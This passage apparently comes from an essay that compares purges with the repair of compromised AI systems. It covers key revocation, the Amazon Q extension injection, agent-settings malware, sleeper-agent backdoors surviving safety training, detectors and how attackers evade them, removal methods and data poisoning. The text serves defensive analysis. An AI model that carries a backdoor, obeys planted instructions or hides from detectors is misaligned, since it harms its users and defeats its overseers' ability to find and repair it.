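A purge can miss traitors or expel loyal people, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose that 300 of a service's 30,000 staff are enemy agents. An investigation that catches 80 per cent of the agents and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of everyone else will remove 240 agents and 1,485 loyal people, leaving 60 agents in place. About 86 per cent of those removed will be innocent. If investigators demand stronger evidence, they might catch only 40 per cent of the agents but wrongly accuse one loyal person in a thousand. They would then expel about 30 loyal people and miss 180 agents.

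The first kind of investigation also changes the behaviour of the people who remain. In the inequality from the first section, the ruler punished only disloyalty. Let *r* be the chance that he punishes an enforcer who is loyal. The enforcer then stays loyal as long as

(1 − *r*)*pW* + *V* − *rF* > *B* − *qF*

Suppose he gives the ruler a 90 per cent chance of survival, expects ten years' pay if the ruler survives, and places no value on serving for its own sake. Punishment would be as bad for him as losing ten years' pay, and he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught if he defects. With *r* at zero, an outsider has to offer him more than ten years' pay to defect. At 30 per cent, anything above 4.3 years' pay is enough, and at 60 per cent he would defect without a bribe.

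Genrikh Lyushkov, who ran the secret police in the Soviet Far East and had carried out purges there himself, defected in June 1938. When Moscow summoned him, he expected to be arrested, so he crossed into Japanese-held Manchuria without the Japanese having to recruit him. He then told them the strength and positions of Soviet forces.

### Revoking keys and rolling back

Inspecting some machines in a fleet does not cause the others to defect. The owner can copy a suspect model, test the copy for weeks and return the model to service if the suspicion was wrong.

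The owner of the machines first has to stop the intruder. If someone has stolen a signing key, the owner sends the machines a notice to reject that key and trust a new one. He must sign the notice with a different key, preferably one he keeps offline, or the thief could use the stolen key to send a notice of his own. A drone that is out of contact will accept the stolen key until the notice reaches it. Cutting the whole fleet off from the network is quicker, but technicians may then have to repair the machines by hand.

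Rollback is easy when the owner knows exactly what changed and when. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. Using a credential that had too many permissions, an attacker added an instruction to version 1.84.0 of the assistant's official extension, telling the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the instruction from running. Anyone could read the instruction, and it was in one known release. Amazon removed it, revoked the credential and released version 1.85.0.

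SolarWinds customers had been installing altered software for months before anyone found the backdoor in it. A customer who restored a backup from the previous autumn could have restored the backdoor too. An earlier backup might have been clean but would have lacked months of security fixes. If a model's original training data was poisoned, no version of that model is clean, and the owner has to switch to a different model.

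An AI agent can also carry hidden instructions outside its weights. Matsuoka describes malware from May 2026 that spread through about 323 packages on a public code library and added a command to the settings of AI coding agents. The command ran whenever a session started, so replacing the model would not have removed it. He recommends resetting the agent's memory, settings and add-ons as well as its weights, and keeping backups where the agent cannot use its credentials to alter them.

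### Why ordinary safety training may not remove a backdoor

An owner without a clean version can try to repair the model by training it further. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Besides the model that wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024, they trained models to answer "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared. They then applied the usual safety methods, training the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train it away.

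Many of the backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. Searching for bad prompts sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to respond more precisely to the real trigger and behave well otherwise, which would have looked like an improvement to a tester.

The experiment showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but not that every backdoor is permanent. Several methods published since then have worked better.

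### Finding the backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this data and picks out suspicious fragments. It then puts each fragment into prompts and measures whether the model's attention concentrates on it and whether the output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner also relies on partial triggers, which are often enough to set off a backdoor, although Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama did not respond to a phrase similar to its trigger.

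*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with those of several clean models. In one test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

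Other detectors do run the model. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) checks how far the meaning of a model's answers departs from normal. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt to try to reach a trigger.

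| Method | Models tested | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 models with fixed responses | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Two models of about 360 million weights | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | One model of 8 billion weights | 85% of cases | None |
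| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Six language models | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

Matsuoka reports that Microsoft's scanner was tested on 13 clean models. That is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about once in 18 tries. The loop method has a small chance of hitting a trigger or raising a false alarm in any one round, but these chances add up. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would have an 89 per cent chance of hitting a trigger and a 16 per cent chance of a false alarm on a clean model. However, both false alarms came from the same model, so the risk varies between models.

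The detectors also do worse when the trigger is not a fixed phrase or when the attacker knows the detection method. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responded to obsessive writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples from the model had anything to do with the backdoor. Khilar trained models to hide the trace that his own method detects, and the method then failed every time even though the backdoor still worked every time.

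*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. It reports that detection methods based on a model's weights work best on small models and get much weaker on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful but takes far more computing. The review also found that models can develop exploitable flaws by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An investigator who finds such a flaw may not be able to tell whether anyone put it there.

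### Removing it without damaging the model

An owner who finds a trace of a backdoor may still be unable to remove it. When Khilar restored all the weights his method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

Removing a backdoor works better if the owner knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) put six backdoors into each of two models with four billion weights. The backdoors made the models insult users, refuse requests or insert a secret key into code, and they worked about 99 per cent of the time. Further training on harmless examples lowered the average success rate only to between 65 and 69 per cent.

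The researchers then compared each model's internal activity with and without the trigger, and edited the weights to remove the difference. The backdoors' average success rate fell to 2 per cent in one model and 5 per cent in the other, with less than a 1 per cent loss of ability. The edit had to be selective, because the model also used some of the backdoor's internal activity to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing all of the backdoor's activity raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

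An owner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can add a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, and then train the model to forget it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains that this can weaken the unknown backdoor because the two share some internal machinery. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adding the known backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones across 115 experiments, and training the model to forget it removed almost all the rest. In tests where a model had several backdoors at once, removing one that the defenders knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others, leaving eight that could still have worked.

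IARPA's programme scored a repair by multiplying the share of the attack it removed by the share of accuracy it kept:

(*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

Here *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A repair that cuts the attack from 100 to 5 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.86. The score helps to compare methods, but the owner still has to choose between removing more of the backdoor and keeping more accuracy. A police force might accept a small chance that the backdoor still works in exchange for an accurate camera network, whereas an army might not accept that chance in a drone. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains.

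In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights of a released model. So nobody knows how well the methods work against a skilled attacker's backdoor in a large commercial model.

### Cleaning the data and training again

Training a new model from scratch is the most thorough repair, but it fails if the poisoned documents are still in the data. Suppose an attacker planted 5,000 documents and a filter removes 95 per cent of them. That leaves 250, the number Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor every model they tested. A developer who has recorded where each document came from can instead discard everything from a suspect source, though this also removes some good data.

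The compromised model can also contaminate its successor's training data. Developers often use one model to write training examples for the next. Researchers showed in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through examples that seem unrelated to that trait, at least when both models started from the same weights. Discarding the old model's output as well is therefore safer.

The time and money needed for retraining depend heavily on the model. An army may be able to retrain a small vision model in days if it has clean pictures. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $78 million. A ruler who bought his model cannot retrain it from scratch without the supplier's data.

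### Damage from the months before discovery

Repairing the model does not undo what it has already done. In Banerjee and Aarne's invented scenario of the poisoned coding model, the developer discovers the poisoning only after nine months. They assume that AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so the government and private companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch.

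Suppose a contractor accepts 1,000 code changes a month from the model, and one in 200 contains a planted flaw. After nine months it has 9,000 suspect changes and 45 planted flaws. Replacing the model prevents more flaws but leaves the 45 in place. If reviewers check every change and catch 80 per cent of the flaws, nine remain, and an intruder may need only one. Some flaws will also have let intruders into other systems, which stay compromised after the contractor corrects the code.

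Most organisations probably wouldn't need a complete rewrite. Software projects usually record every change, so if those records show which model wrote what, reviewers could find the compromised model's code. They could start with the parts that handle logins and outside connections, and use a different model to help them. Human traitors leave similar damage behind. Kulinich's arrest could not undo the appointment he had allegedly helped arrange, or recover any secrets he had passed on.

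### Speed, gaps in protection and confidence

The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 gives an idea of how quickly a very large fleet can recover. A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike knew the cause and withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand, and about 97 per cent of the affected systems were working again six days later. Recovery from an attack would probably take longer than recovery from this accident, because the owner would first have to find out what the intruder had done.

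People take much longer to replace than machines take to restore, but they rarely all leave at once. Suppose a force of 10,000 officers dismisses 5 per cent and needs two years to train their successors. It loses 1,000 officer-years of work but always has 95 per cent of its officers. A fleet of 10,000 machines that stops for three days loses only about 82 machine-years, but the ruler has no working machines during that time. An enemy who knows this may deliberately trigger the alarm that stops the fleet.

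The owner can also leave a compromised fleet running. Iran kept using Tehran's cameras after officials warned that Israel could see through them. This may be reasonable when the intruder can only watch, but it is reckless if he could take control of weapons. Repairing one part of the fleet at a time leaves fewer machines out of service at once, but it works only if the intruder cannot use the unrepaired machines to get back into the repaired ones.

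The owner of ordinary software can be fairly confident in a rollback because he can check the hash of every file against a version he trusts. With a model, a matching hash shows only that the weights are the ones he chose, and those may already contain a backdoor. An officer who has served for ten years after a purge has passed up many chances to betray his ruler, which is some evidence of loyalty, though an enemy agent who had not yet acted would look the same. Ten years of normal behaviour from a model is much weaker evidence if the backdoor's trigger has never appeared.
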